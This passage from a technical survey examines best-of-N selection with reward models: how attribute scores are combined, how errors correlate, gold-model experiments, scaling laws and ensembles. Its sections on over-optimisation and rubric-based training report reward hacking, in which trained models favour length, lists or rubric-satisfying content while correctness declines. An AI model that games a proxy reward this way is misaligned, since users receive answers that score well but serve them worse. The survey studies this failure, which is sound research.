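The link between Q and V_N holds much more generally than the three error types. It requires independent draws from the base model and a fixed ranking, but no assumption about why the reward model errs. It also applies unchanged when the score combines several attributes. An aggregation rule affects the outcome only by changing which responses rank highest and how good those responses are.

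## What combining attributes does to scoring errors

Averaging several attribute scores cancels the errors that differ between attributes and keeps the errors they share. A small model, with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. It assumes that every attribute score measures the same true reward R, plus an error of its own:

score on attribute k = R + e_k

R has variance 1, each error has variance s², and any two errors have correlation c.

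### The error left in a mean

The mean of K scores is R plus the mean of the K errors. The variance of that mean error adds up K variances of s² and K(K − 1) covariances of cs², and divides the total by K²:

error variance of the mean = s²(c + (1 − c)/K)

Adding attributes shrinks only the second term. The correlation between the mean and true reward is 1/√(1 + error variance). If true reward and errors are normally distributed, the expected gain from BoN is again this correlation times a_N, which is 1.77 at N = 16. Plant breeders use the same rule. *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* gives the response to selection as selection intensity times accuracy times the standard deviation of breeding values, where accuracy is a correlation.

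The table uses s² = 1.

| Selector | Error variance | Correlation with true reward | Expected gain at N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| Mean of five, independent errors | 0.20 | 0.91 | 1.61 |
| Mean of five, c = 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 1.36 |
| Mean of unlimited attributes, c = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 1.40 |
| No error | 0 | 1.00 | 1.77 |

Averaging five attributes with independent errors improves selection as much as raising N from 16 to about 54 with one attribute. When c = 0.6, it helps only as much as raising N to about 23. At that value of c, the shared part makes up 60% of the error variance for a single attribute but 88% for the mean, so whatever bias the attributes share accounts for most of an averaged selector's mistakes.

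### How strongly errors correlate in practice

By the same formula, five attributes with error correlation c are worth 5/(1 + 4c) independent ones, or about 1.5 when c = 0.6. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this count to nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 human annotators had each labelled. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or with an established statistical method for noisy annotators, closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and that prediction. Reweighting doesn't help in the small model either. When all errors have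 equal variance and equal correlation, equal weights are the best possible, and no other weighting gets above 0.77.

A panel of judges can still help when their errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations that checked product data for online shops were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel outperformed each of its members. Error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

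These judges all answered the same question, whereas attribute scores measure different things but usually come from a single model. The closest measurement comes from essay marking. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo, the correlation that remains between one judge's scores for different traits of an essay after the essay's overall quality is removed. It averaged 0.26 across twelve language models and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. If reward-model attributes behaved the same way, the mean of five attribute scores would correlate with true reward at 0.84 for the average halo and 0.79 for the highest.

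Human raters show halo too. The study compared people and models directly on two sets of essays. The human values were 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, where the model median was 0.19, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second, where the model median was 0.37. Multi-attribute reward models learn from human ratings of this kind, so some of the shared error may already be in their training labels.

The design of the reward model may add more errors that are shared across scores. Wang and colleagues compute all five HelpSteer2 scores with one linear layer from the same internal summary of the response, so anything wrong in this summary can affect every score. Researchers who use language models as judges often ask about each criterion in a separate call instead. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) made this its main setting to avoid halo, where the judgment of one criterion influences the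 scores on others. Separate calls take more compute, and they can't remove a bias that is present in every call.

### When one attribute beats the mean

A plain mean treats all attributes as equally reliable. Suppose one attribute has an error variance of 0.25 and the other four each have an error variance of 4.

| Rule | Correlation, independent errors | Correlation, c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Good attribute alone | 0.89 | 0.89 |
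| Plain mean of all five | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Weights inversely proportional to error variance | 0.91 | 0.83 |

With independent errors, the plain mean lowers the expected gain at N = 16 from 1.58 to 1.37. Averaging one good attribute with K − 1 weak ones of equal error variance helps only if that variance is less than K + 1 times the good one's. Here K = 5, so the limit is six times, but the actual ratio is sixteen.

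The inverse-variance weights are 0.8 for the good attribute and 0.05 for each weak one. The resulting score is slightly more accurate than the good attribute alone when errors are independent, but less accurate when they are correlated. Once c exceeds 0.25 in this example, the best weights for the weak attributes are negative, because a weak score higher than the good one then suggests that the good one is too high. Few developers would trust such weights, because the weights depend on error correlations that are hard to estimate without a measure of true reward.

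Real attributes seem to differ in reliability. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, trained small classifiers on the internal representations of existing reward models to test how well each model captures six attributes. No model ranked high on all six. UltraRM-13B reached 74.5% on helpfulness but only 54.5% on harmlessness, a two-way choice, while GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B reached 71.1% and 90.9%. These figures don't give error variances directly, because the classifiers use the models' internal representations rather than their scores, but they suggest that the best attribute to rely on varies between reward models.

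### Means, minimums and the error tail

Correlation describes typical responses, but at large N the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, which the mean and the minimum change in different ways. In the model, the mean of the scores is R plus the mean error, and the minimum is R plus the lowest error. The minimum therefore has a large positive error only if every attribute has one on the same response.

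An error has a power-law tail of index v if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks like t^(−v), as it does for Student-t errors with v degrees of freedom. If K such errors are independent, the chance that all of them exceed t is the product of their individual chances, so their minimum has index Kv. Their mean still has index v, because an extreme sum almost always comes from one extreme term. *Causal discovery in heavy-tailed models* (2019) states this property for tails of similar weight, and *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) also treats sums whose terms have different indices, where the heaviest tail determines the sum's index.

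For example, let v = 3 and let one attribute's error exceed 10 once in 1,000 responses.

| Selector | Chance of an error above 10 |
|---|---|
| One attribute | 1 in 1,000 |
| Mean of five | about 1 in 25,000 |
| Minimum of five | 1 in 10¹⁵ |

To push the mean error above 10, a single error has to exceed about 50. Such an error is 125 times rarer than one above 10, but any of the five attributes can produce it, so the mean exceeds 10 25 times less often than a single error does. In the far tail, the mean therefore behaves at N = 25,000 as one attribute does at N = 1,000. If answers are either right or wrong and half are right, the selected answer is correct about 58% of the time at that point, and accuracy is still falling as N grows. Averaging delays the decline but doesn't prevent it, and with v = 1 it doesn't even delay it, because the mean then has the same tail as a single error.

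The minimum of five has index 15, which in theory is still heavy-tailed. However, in simulations by Gui and colleagues, the decline was already borderline at index 10, so at index 15 it would be hard to detect with the values of N that people use. The attribute with the lightest tail also limits the tail of the minimum. If one attribute has independent normal errors and the other four have power-law errors, the minimum has a tail at least as light as the normal one, while the mean keeps the power-law tail.

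But taking the minimum also means that one large negative error is enough to give a good response a low score. With five independent normal errors of variance 1, the minimum has a correlation of 0.83 with true reward, compared with 0.91 for the mean. At small N, where extreme errors are rare, the mean is the better choice in this model.

With Laplace errors, accuracy levels off as N grows, and combining attributes by their minimum or their mean raises that limit equally. With one attribute of error scale 1 and half of the base model's answers correct, the limit is 73.1%. With three independent attributes, the tail of the combined error shrinks like e^(−3t) for the minimum and like t²e^(−3t) for the mean, but Gui and colleagues prove that the extra factor of t² doesn't affect the limit. Under either rule, the limiting log-odds that the top-ranked answer is correct rise from 1 to 3, which corresponds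 to an accuracy of 95.3%.

A high probability of correctness is reached at a lower score with the minimum across attributes than with the mean. A response whose minimum score exceeds 1 is correct with probability 95.3%, and about 6.6% of responses meet that threshold, so 64 samples almost always include one. With the mean, the probability is 88% at a score of 2 and 92% at a score of 4.

Some rules protect the worst attribute without taking a minimum for each response. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) finds the attribute weights that make the candidates score worst as a group, then returns the candidate with the highest weighted sum. Applied to whole responses, this is a form of BoN. Depending on the method's main setting, the weights range from nearly even to almost all on one attribute. When one attribute has almost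 all the weight, the selector is as exposed to that attribute's errors as a single-attribute selector, so it lacks the minimum's protection against rare large errors.

### Errors that all attributes share

All of these improvements in the tail depend on the errors being independent. Suppose each error is the sum of a part specific to its attribute and a part common to all attributes. Taking the mean or the minimum leaves the common part unchanged. If the common part follows a Laplace distribution with scale 1, the plateau can't exceed 73.1%, regardless of the number of attributes. If it has a power-law tail of index v, the minimum also has index v.

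A preference for longer answers is the most obvious error that several attribute scores could share. A longer answer can seem more helpful, complete and well explained without being better, which raises several scores at once. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a model trained against lists of separately judged criteria. Even with a strong judge, the gains were concentrated in completeness and in criteria that reward the presence of some content, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. Judges using the criteria preferred the trained model, but judges asked for an overall verdict preferred the original. The improvements were correlated with longer answers containing more claims, which does not establish that length caused them. Training can also push a model further than selection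 from its ordinary output can.

The same experiments suggest that replacing the judge doesn't remove shared errors. A weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as a strong one, but the two made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. The most common mistake was crediting a criterion that had two requirements when the answer met only one.

Length bias can favour short answers as well as long ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems. One of them, based on DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The other four did better on concise solutions, and the one with the largest gap scored 81.2% on concise solutions and 56.2% on verbose ones. Averaging models with opposite biases could cancel some of the error, but averaging attributes from one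 model can't if they are all biased in the same direction.

### The attribute that varies most

The scale of the scores also determines which errors matter. An attribute on which all candidates score the same can't affect the choice, however high its average. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that, when scores are uncorrelated, the correlation between one score and their unweighted sum is that score's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum.

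In the toy example, two scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5, and their correlations with the sum are 0.20 and 0.98. At N = 16, the response with the highest sum is expected to be 1.73 standard deviations above average on the second score but only 0.35 on the first.

Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using an accuracy score and a readability score that varied more. When they trained a Llama model on the raw sum of the two, its readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, it returned a simple English sentence instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. When they divided each score by its standard deviation among the candidates before adding, readability rose only to 0.69 and accuracy rose to 0.66. An independent judge preferred this version to the untrained model 68.8% of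 the time, compared with 35.6% for the version trained on the raw sum.

The problem remains when the weights are explicit. *ParetoSlider* (2026), a paper on training image generators, proves that adding raw scores multiplies the intended ratio of two weights by the ratio of the scores' standard deviations. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, correctness has a standard deviation of 1.27 and coherence 0.65, because most responses are close to the top mark for coherence. The goodness score weights correctness 1.8 times as heavily as coherence. If the reward model's scores vary as the human ratings do, correctness has about 3.5 times as much influence on the ranking as coherence.

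Dividing by the standard deviation can help or hurt, because the spread of a score can come from real differences or from error. In the example with one good and four weak attributes, the weak scores vary more only because they contain more error, so standardising reduces their influence. This raises the correlation from 0.78 to 0.82 when errors are independent, which is still below the 0.89 of the good attribute alone. But if 16 responses are all equally coherent, the small differences in their coherence scores are mostly noise, and standardising magnifies them. *DVAO* (2026), a training method, does the reverse and gives more weight to scores that vary more within a batch, but it has the same limitation, since spread alone doesn't show whether a score is informative.

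### Attributes that measure different things

The model's main weakness is its first assumption, that attributes are repeated measurements of one quality. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, only correctness comes close to being a second measurement of helpfulness. Coherence has a correlation of 0.50 with helpfulness, complexity has one of 0.18, and verbosity is nearly unrelated to it. Averaging a helpfulness score with a verbosity score therefore mixes in a different quality instead of cancelling errors in the helpfulness score.

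Whether that is good depends on what the user wants. Suppose correctness and brevity are independent, each with variance 1, and the reward model scores each with an independent error of variance 1.

| What the user wants | Correlation of the correctness score alone | Correlation of the plain mean |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and brevity equally | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Correctness only | 0.71 | 0.50 |

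The scores and their errors are identical in both rows. The mean wins in the first row because it covers both things the user cares about, but loses in the second because half of what it averages is irrelevant to the user.

Breeders face the same situation when they select for yield and disease resistance together. *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* describes their standard tool, the linear selection index. Overall merit is a weighted sum of traits, and the expected gain is proportional to the correlation between this merit and the index used to select. Breeders can use statistics to find the best index for a given definition of merit, but someone must first choose the weights that define it.

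The case for using the minimum score also depends on whether the attributes measure the same quality. If they do, one very low score among high ones is probably an error, or a sign that the high ones are wrong. If the attributes measure different things, the low score may be accurate, as with the long but correct response B in the kettle example.

The attributes may omit some of what users value. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) used a reward model to score responses on the five HelpSteer2 attributes and compared the scores with people's choices of the better-personalised response. The choices correlated only weakly with each of the five scores, so reweighting the scores would do little to help a selector find the response that suits a particular user.

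## Experiments with a model standing in for human judgement

The theory leaves open what kinds of errors real reward models make. Finding out requires measuring true reward at large N, which involves more responses than people can grade. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, or 12.5 million in all. Generating and scoring them took about 700 hours of GPU time. By contrast, Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of paid work to collect about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries.

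### The gold-reward-model design

The usual substitute for human judges is a gold reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used one both to label the training data for smaller reward models and to grade the responses those models selected. The procedure for BoN has five steps.

1. Draw pairs of responses to many prompts from the base model.
2. Score both responses in each pair with the gold model, and record the higher-scoring one as preferred.
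3. Train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these choices.
4. Draw a large pool of responses to each test prompt, and score every response with both models.
5. For each N, select by proxy score and record the gold score of the winner.

The gold score counts as true reward by definition, so researchers can see exactly where it peaks. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the size of the proxy or the number of comparisons it learns from. With human judges, measuring true reward at each value of N would take many labels, because the differences between neighbouring values are small.

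### What a gold model cannot show about people

The design measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from human judgement. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, and one of their examples illustrates it. They asked a base model "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 30,000, it selected a sentence about potholes that let in water and damage passing vehicles. That answer scored 0.55, so the experiment counts it as an improvement.

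Gold and proxy models are often built in similar ways, and comparing them doesn't reveal the flaws they share. In the 2023 conference version of their paper, Gao and colleagues add that the method can give only a lower bound on over-optimisation. They expect the underestimate to grow as the proxy approaches the gold model in size.

Conclusions can also depend on the choice of gold model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers then used smaller judge models to train story-writing models, which is a different kind of optimisation from BoN. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered directly. Yet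 in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold model gave higher ratings to the story-writing models trained with direct judges. A limited follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive, so this result may not hold with other gold models.

A gold model is also more consistent than people. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, however small the difference. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons. Later experiments therefore add random errors to the labels.

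### The first best-of-N curves

Stiennon and colleagues did use human judges for their BoN curves. They drew summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters and selected among up to 2,048 of them, which corresponds to a KL of about 6.6. They compared three learned reward models with ROUGE, the word-overlap metric that peaked early. BoN suited this comparison because differences in the metrics' scales don't affect it.

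ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with human labellers on about 57% of pairs from an ordinary fine-tuned model, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, when both summaries came from a model trained on human feedback. The learned reward models agreed with labellers on 62% of such pairs, but they were biased towards longer summaries. When an edit meant to improve a summary also shortened it, the largest reward model tested preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges.

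Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a gold model of 6 billion parameters and tested proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. They shifted the gold scores so that the base model's average was zero and scaled them to a standard deviation of 1. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the average gold score under BoN follows

gold score = d(α − βd)

The coefficient α is the curve's initial slope, and β determines how quickly the curve bends down. Both depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to the base model's average at d = α/β. Because d is the square root of the KL, the KL there is four times its value at the peak.

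The next table uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.35.

| N | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 1.43 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | about 0 |

If β were half as large, the peak would be twice as high and would move from N = 20 to about N = 9,500. A fairly small change in β can therefore greatly change the best N.

The team chose this formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000 well, where the KL is about 10. That makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact. But the formula describes averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave differently. On the riddle, the gold score rose to 0.48 at N = 10, fell to −0.34 at N = 100 and rose again to 0.55 at N = 30,000.

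The first part of the formula, αd, matches the theory for normally distributed errors, in which gains grow like √(2 log N), roughly in proportion to d. Normal errors that are independent of quality can't make true reward fall, so the second part needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. The fitted curve also drops below the base model's average if extended far enough, which the independent errors in the earlier examples can't cause.

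A smaller replication found the same rise and fall. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) used a gold model with 2.8 billion parameters and proxies with 1 billion, trained on 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 examples. The average rank correlation between proxy and gold scores rose with the amount of data, from 0.19 to 0.33 to 0.36.

### Reward-model size and training data

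Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and β fell as the proxy grew. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also compares a strong reward model with a weak one and warns of over-optimisation when the reward model is poor.

The size of the base model mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared base models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gave better responses before selection and gained less from it, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. This suggests that the best N depends mainly on the reward model, though two sizes are weak evidence.

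More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data made little difference. The average Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave substantially better gold scores.

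Stiennon and colleagues measured similar effects with human labels, but on reward model accuracy rather than best-of-N results. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the reward model's number of parameters raised it by about 1.8.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data, so it remained unclear how much selection a given number of comparisons can support.

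### A law for data and selection pressure

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and selection may move the output by at most K in KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows like

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit, so stronger selection helps only while K is smaller. Once log M is smaller, only more data can raise the limit.

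The law comes from a simplified model. There is a large universe of possible responses, and the true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Annotators compare M pairs without knowing which prompt will come next. Each response is then suitable for that prompt with probability p. A selector sees the comparisons and picks a suitable response, while staying within an average KL of K from a base model that ignores reward. Aouad and colleagues prove that its expected gain over μ satisfies

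gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof has two halves, one for each limit.

The half about K uses a standard inequality from information theory. For any function f, and any distributions P and Q,

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[e^f]

Let P describe the selector's choices and Q the base model's, and let f be t times the chosen response's reward above μ, for some t > 0. The left side is then t times the gain. The base model ignores reward, so the reward of its choice is normally distributed and the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

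gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

For the half about M, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The selector has no information about the other responses, so their expected reward is μ. The gain is therefore at most the expected lead over μ of the best suitable response among those compared, counted as zero if none exceeds μ. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are suitable. The argument that bounds the maximum of N normal draws by √(2 log N) then gives an upper bound on the gain of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where the extra 1 accounts for the zero.

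Neither half depends on how the selector uses the comparisons, so a better training method can't beat the bound within this model. The bound also holds when annotators sometimes choose the worse response.

The paper shows that the law is close to the best possible by constructing a selector that nearly reaches the bound. The selector compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which uses at most M comparisons and reveals their full ranking. It then picks the highest-ranked suitable response, or the best of a random subset when K is small. Its gain is about σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when both terms in the minimum are large. For large M, this is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound.

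The bound implies that gains level off, but not that they reverse. In the constructed example, the proxy is the exact expected reward given the comparisons, so optimising it harder never lowers the expected reward. A real proxy lacks this guarantee, so selecting beyond the limit may reduce the true reward as well as waste samples.

The model's main weakness is that a comparison gives information only about responses that have been compared. Real reward models are useful because they generalise to text they were not trained on. The parameter p roughly substitutes for this generalisation by setting how often old comparisons are relevant to a new prompt. The theorem therefore suggests a formula for real reward models, but only experiments can show whether they follow it.

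### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts that users had sent to a public chatbot-comparison site, about a third of which concerned coding. For each prompt they drew 600 responses from a 4-billion-parameter model and paired them into 300 comparisons, for a total of 300,000. The smallest training set had 600 comparisons, from two prompts.

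They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and selected by proxy score with N up to 8,192, a KL of about 8. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold score at any N they tried. With ten sizes of training set, they compared four formulas for how this peak grows with M. Each formula had a free intercept and a free slope. An R² of 1 would mean a perfect fit. These are the results for the smallest proxy trained on error-free labels:

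| Peak gain grows in proportion to | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

Doubling the comparisons from 600 to 1,200 improves the result about as much as doubling them from 150,000 to 300,000, so the result clearly does not grow in proportion to M or √M.

The result held for larger proxies, with an R² of 0.989 at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.972 at 4 billion. It also held when the team replaced BoN with exponential tilting, which gives every response in the pool a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score. When they drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry model, 33.6% of the labels changed and the fits became slightly worse, with an R² of about 0.95 to 0.96.

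√(log M) and log M are hard to tell apart on this data. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M runs from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root is almost a straight line over that range. If the two formulas agree at both ends, they differ in the middle by only about 4% of the total rise. For the smallest proxy, a statistical test showed no difference between them, and with noisy labels log M fitted very slightly better. The square root fitted significantly better only for the two larger proxies with clean labels.

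The choice between log M and √(log M) growth matters little for planning. If a developer goes from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million, the extra gain is about 37% of the whole improvement from 600 to 300,000 under log M, and about 30% under √(log M).

Because the intercept and slope were free, the fits test the shape of the predicted curve but not the size of the predicted gain. The experiment also increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the benefit could have come from more comparisons or from a wider range of prompts. A developer who collected more pairs for the same prompts might see less improvement. The rewards also weren't exactly normally distributed. For four prompts that the team examined, the gold scores were skewed towards low values. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

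### What the law implies for choosing N

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow like log(pM). For BoN, K is close to log N − 1 for large N, so N should grow roughly in proportion to M. The selector they construct reaches its limit earlier, when N is proportional to √M. A developer who quadruples the number of comparisons could therefore try two to four times as many samples, but has no reason to try far more.

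The law doesn't give a value for N, because nobody knows p for a real system. With p = 1, the rule would allow about 800,000 samples for 300,000 comparisons, far more than the experiment tested. The published fits also describe how high the peak is, not the N at which it occurs, so the advice about N rests mainly on the theory. A developer still has to find the best N by measurement, then use the law to estimate how much to change it when the training set grows.

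Gains grow so slowly in both M and N that making selection much better requires a large increase in one or the other. Another option is to train several reward models on the same data and combine their scores.

### Averaging copies of one reward model

Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine an ensemble of five reward models. The members had the same architecture and training data and differed only in random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. The three rules were

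- the mean of the five scores
- the minimum of the five, which the paper calls worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the five, which penalises disagreement.

Suppose four copies agree about response A but one greatly overrates it, while all five agree about response B. With λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for BoN, the rules give these results:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
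|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 6.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| B | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The mean selects A because of one faulty score, while the other two rules select B.

The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the base model 1.4 billion, and the proxies 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The team trained one set of proxies on clean labels and another on labels with 25% reversed, to imitate disagreement between human annotators. N went up to 12,500.

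Ensembles of the 44-million-parameter proxies improved the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the minimum or penalising variance led to no over-optimisation in either case. Taking the mean also led to none with clean labels, but with noisy labels the gold score eventually fell.

This result would be expected under the error-variance model if label noise produced rare large errors that differ between copies, since averaging only dilutes such errors. However, Coste and colleagues didn't measure the tail of the error distribution. The percentages are also for the largest N, where a single model may be well past its peak. A developer who stopped at the best N for a single model would gain less from switching to an ensemble.

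An ensemble needed only a few copies of the proxy to get most of the benefit. Ensembles of four and five performed about equally well in most cases, and noticeably better than ensembles of three. Taking the minimum score and penalising variance both still helped when the proxy had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the base model.

### Errors that every copy shares

Reward models that differ only in their last stage of training may share much of their error. To test this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also varied the pretraining, the earlier and much longer stage in which a model learns from general text. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on every task. This gave them 25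 reward models per task and size, from which they could build ensembles with or without a shared pretraining seed.

The reward models for summaries and assistant dialogue were trained on human preferences rather than a gold model's labels. A larger T5 reward model scored the results.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. For summaries, models of the largest size averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But given the same 64 summaries, two of these models picked the same winner only 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed, and 26% if they didn't.

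When one reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, its average score for the winner was 2.21 higher than for a random summary. The average rise was 1.96 when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, and only 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining seeds. The models with the same seed therefore shared part of the selecting model's overestimate that the others did not.

The next table gives BoN results for the largest reward models, which have 3 billion parameters. The figures show how often the larger reward model used as the judge scored the selected response above an ordinary one.

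| Selector | Summaries, N = 64 | Dialogue, N = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining seed | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Minimum of five, different pretraining seeds | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Using different pretraining seeds more than doubled the benefit of averaging for summaries and added about a point for dialogue. PaLM 2, a separate language model that hadn't seen the preference data, also judged the outputs. Its ratings confirmed the advantage of different pretraining seeds for summaries but showed no significant difference between types of ensemble for dialogue. Single reward models scored significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks.

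The mean beat the minimum in the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, whereas only the mean over-optimised in the noisy-label experiment by Coste and colleagues. The range of N may explain part of the difference, because Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at 64 samples, where the minimum loses some accuracy and rare large errors seldom decide the winner. At the smallest model size, the minimum and another cautious rule did slightly better than the mean on summaries.

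The minimum also requires scores on a common scale, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't guarantee. Adding a constant to all of one model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the ranking under the mean. Under the minimum, however, a model with a very low constant always supplies the lowest score, so its scores alone determine the winner. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty, 0.01 × (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², to the training loss. The penalty pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

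No method of combining the scores removed errors that all the reward models shared. The clearest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which moved the models further from their starting point than BoN did. When the team trained a dialogue model against an ensemble of reward models with different pretraining seeds, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries trained for quality became twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. In each case the individual reward models favoured the same habit, so their scores did not reveal the problem.

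The choice of grader affected how much of this the team could detect. In the reinforcement-learning tests, they found more cases of falling quality with PaLM 2 as the grader than with the larger T5 reward model, which was trained on the same preference data as the models it graded.

Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. Eisenstein and colleagues note in a revised version of their paper that one group trained only a small set of added weights for each copy of the reward model, and another averaged the weights of several copies into a single network. Both methods vary only the fine-tuning, so they don't add the diversity in pretraining that helped most in these experiments.

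## Comparing preference scores, averaged attributes and joint models

An equal average is a natural default for an ensemble because its members all predict the same thing. Attributes measure different things, so a developer has to decide how much weight to give each one and whether a higher score is good or bad.

### Fixed weights in the HelpSteer2 models

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 70 billion and 340 billion parameters and searched for the best attribute weights for each. They ranked responses for training by a goodness score that uses the 70B model's weights but omits the last two attributes.

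| Attribute | 340B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | −0.40 |

Both models penalise verbosity. Under the 70B weights, one extra point of verbosity cancels half a point of correctness. But the weights also reward complexity, so a response that gains a point in both verbosity and complexity scores 0.15 higher. The penalty therefore falls mainly on responses that are wordier without being more complex.

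The helpfulness weight is less than half as large in the 340B model, but the difference probably means little, because helpfulness and correctness ratings are so highly correlated that a search can move weight from one to the other with little effect on the ranking.

NVIDIA's model card, *Llama3 70B SteerLM RM*, recommends the 70B weights to anyone who wants a single score. They are a reasonable default for pairs like those in RewardBench, where Wang and colleagues tuned the goodness score, but nobody chose them by measuring true reward at large N.

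A plain mean of the five attributes gives verbosity a weight of +0.2, so it rewards what both HelpSteer2 models penalise.

### ArmoRM and its gating network

Fixed weights give each attribute the same importance for a maths question as for a dangerous request. *Interpretable Preferences* (Wang et al., 2024) lets the weights depend on the prompt. Its reward model, ArmoRM, scores 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety.

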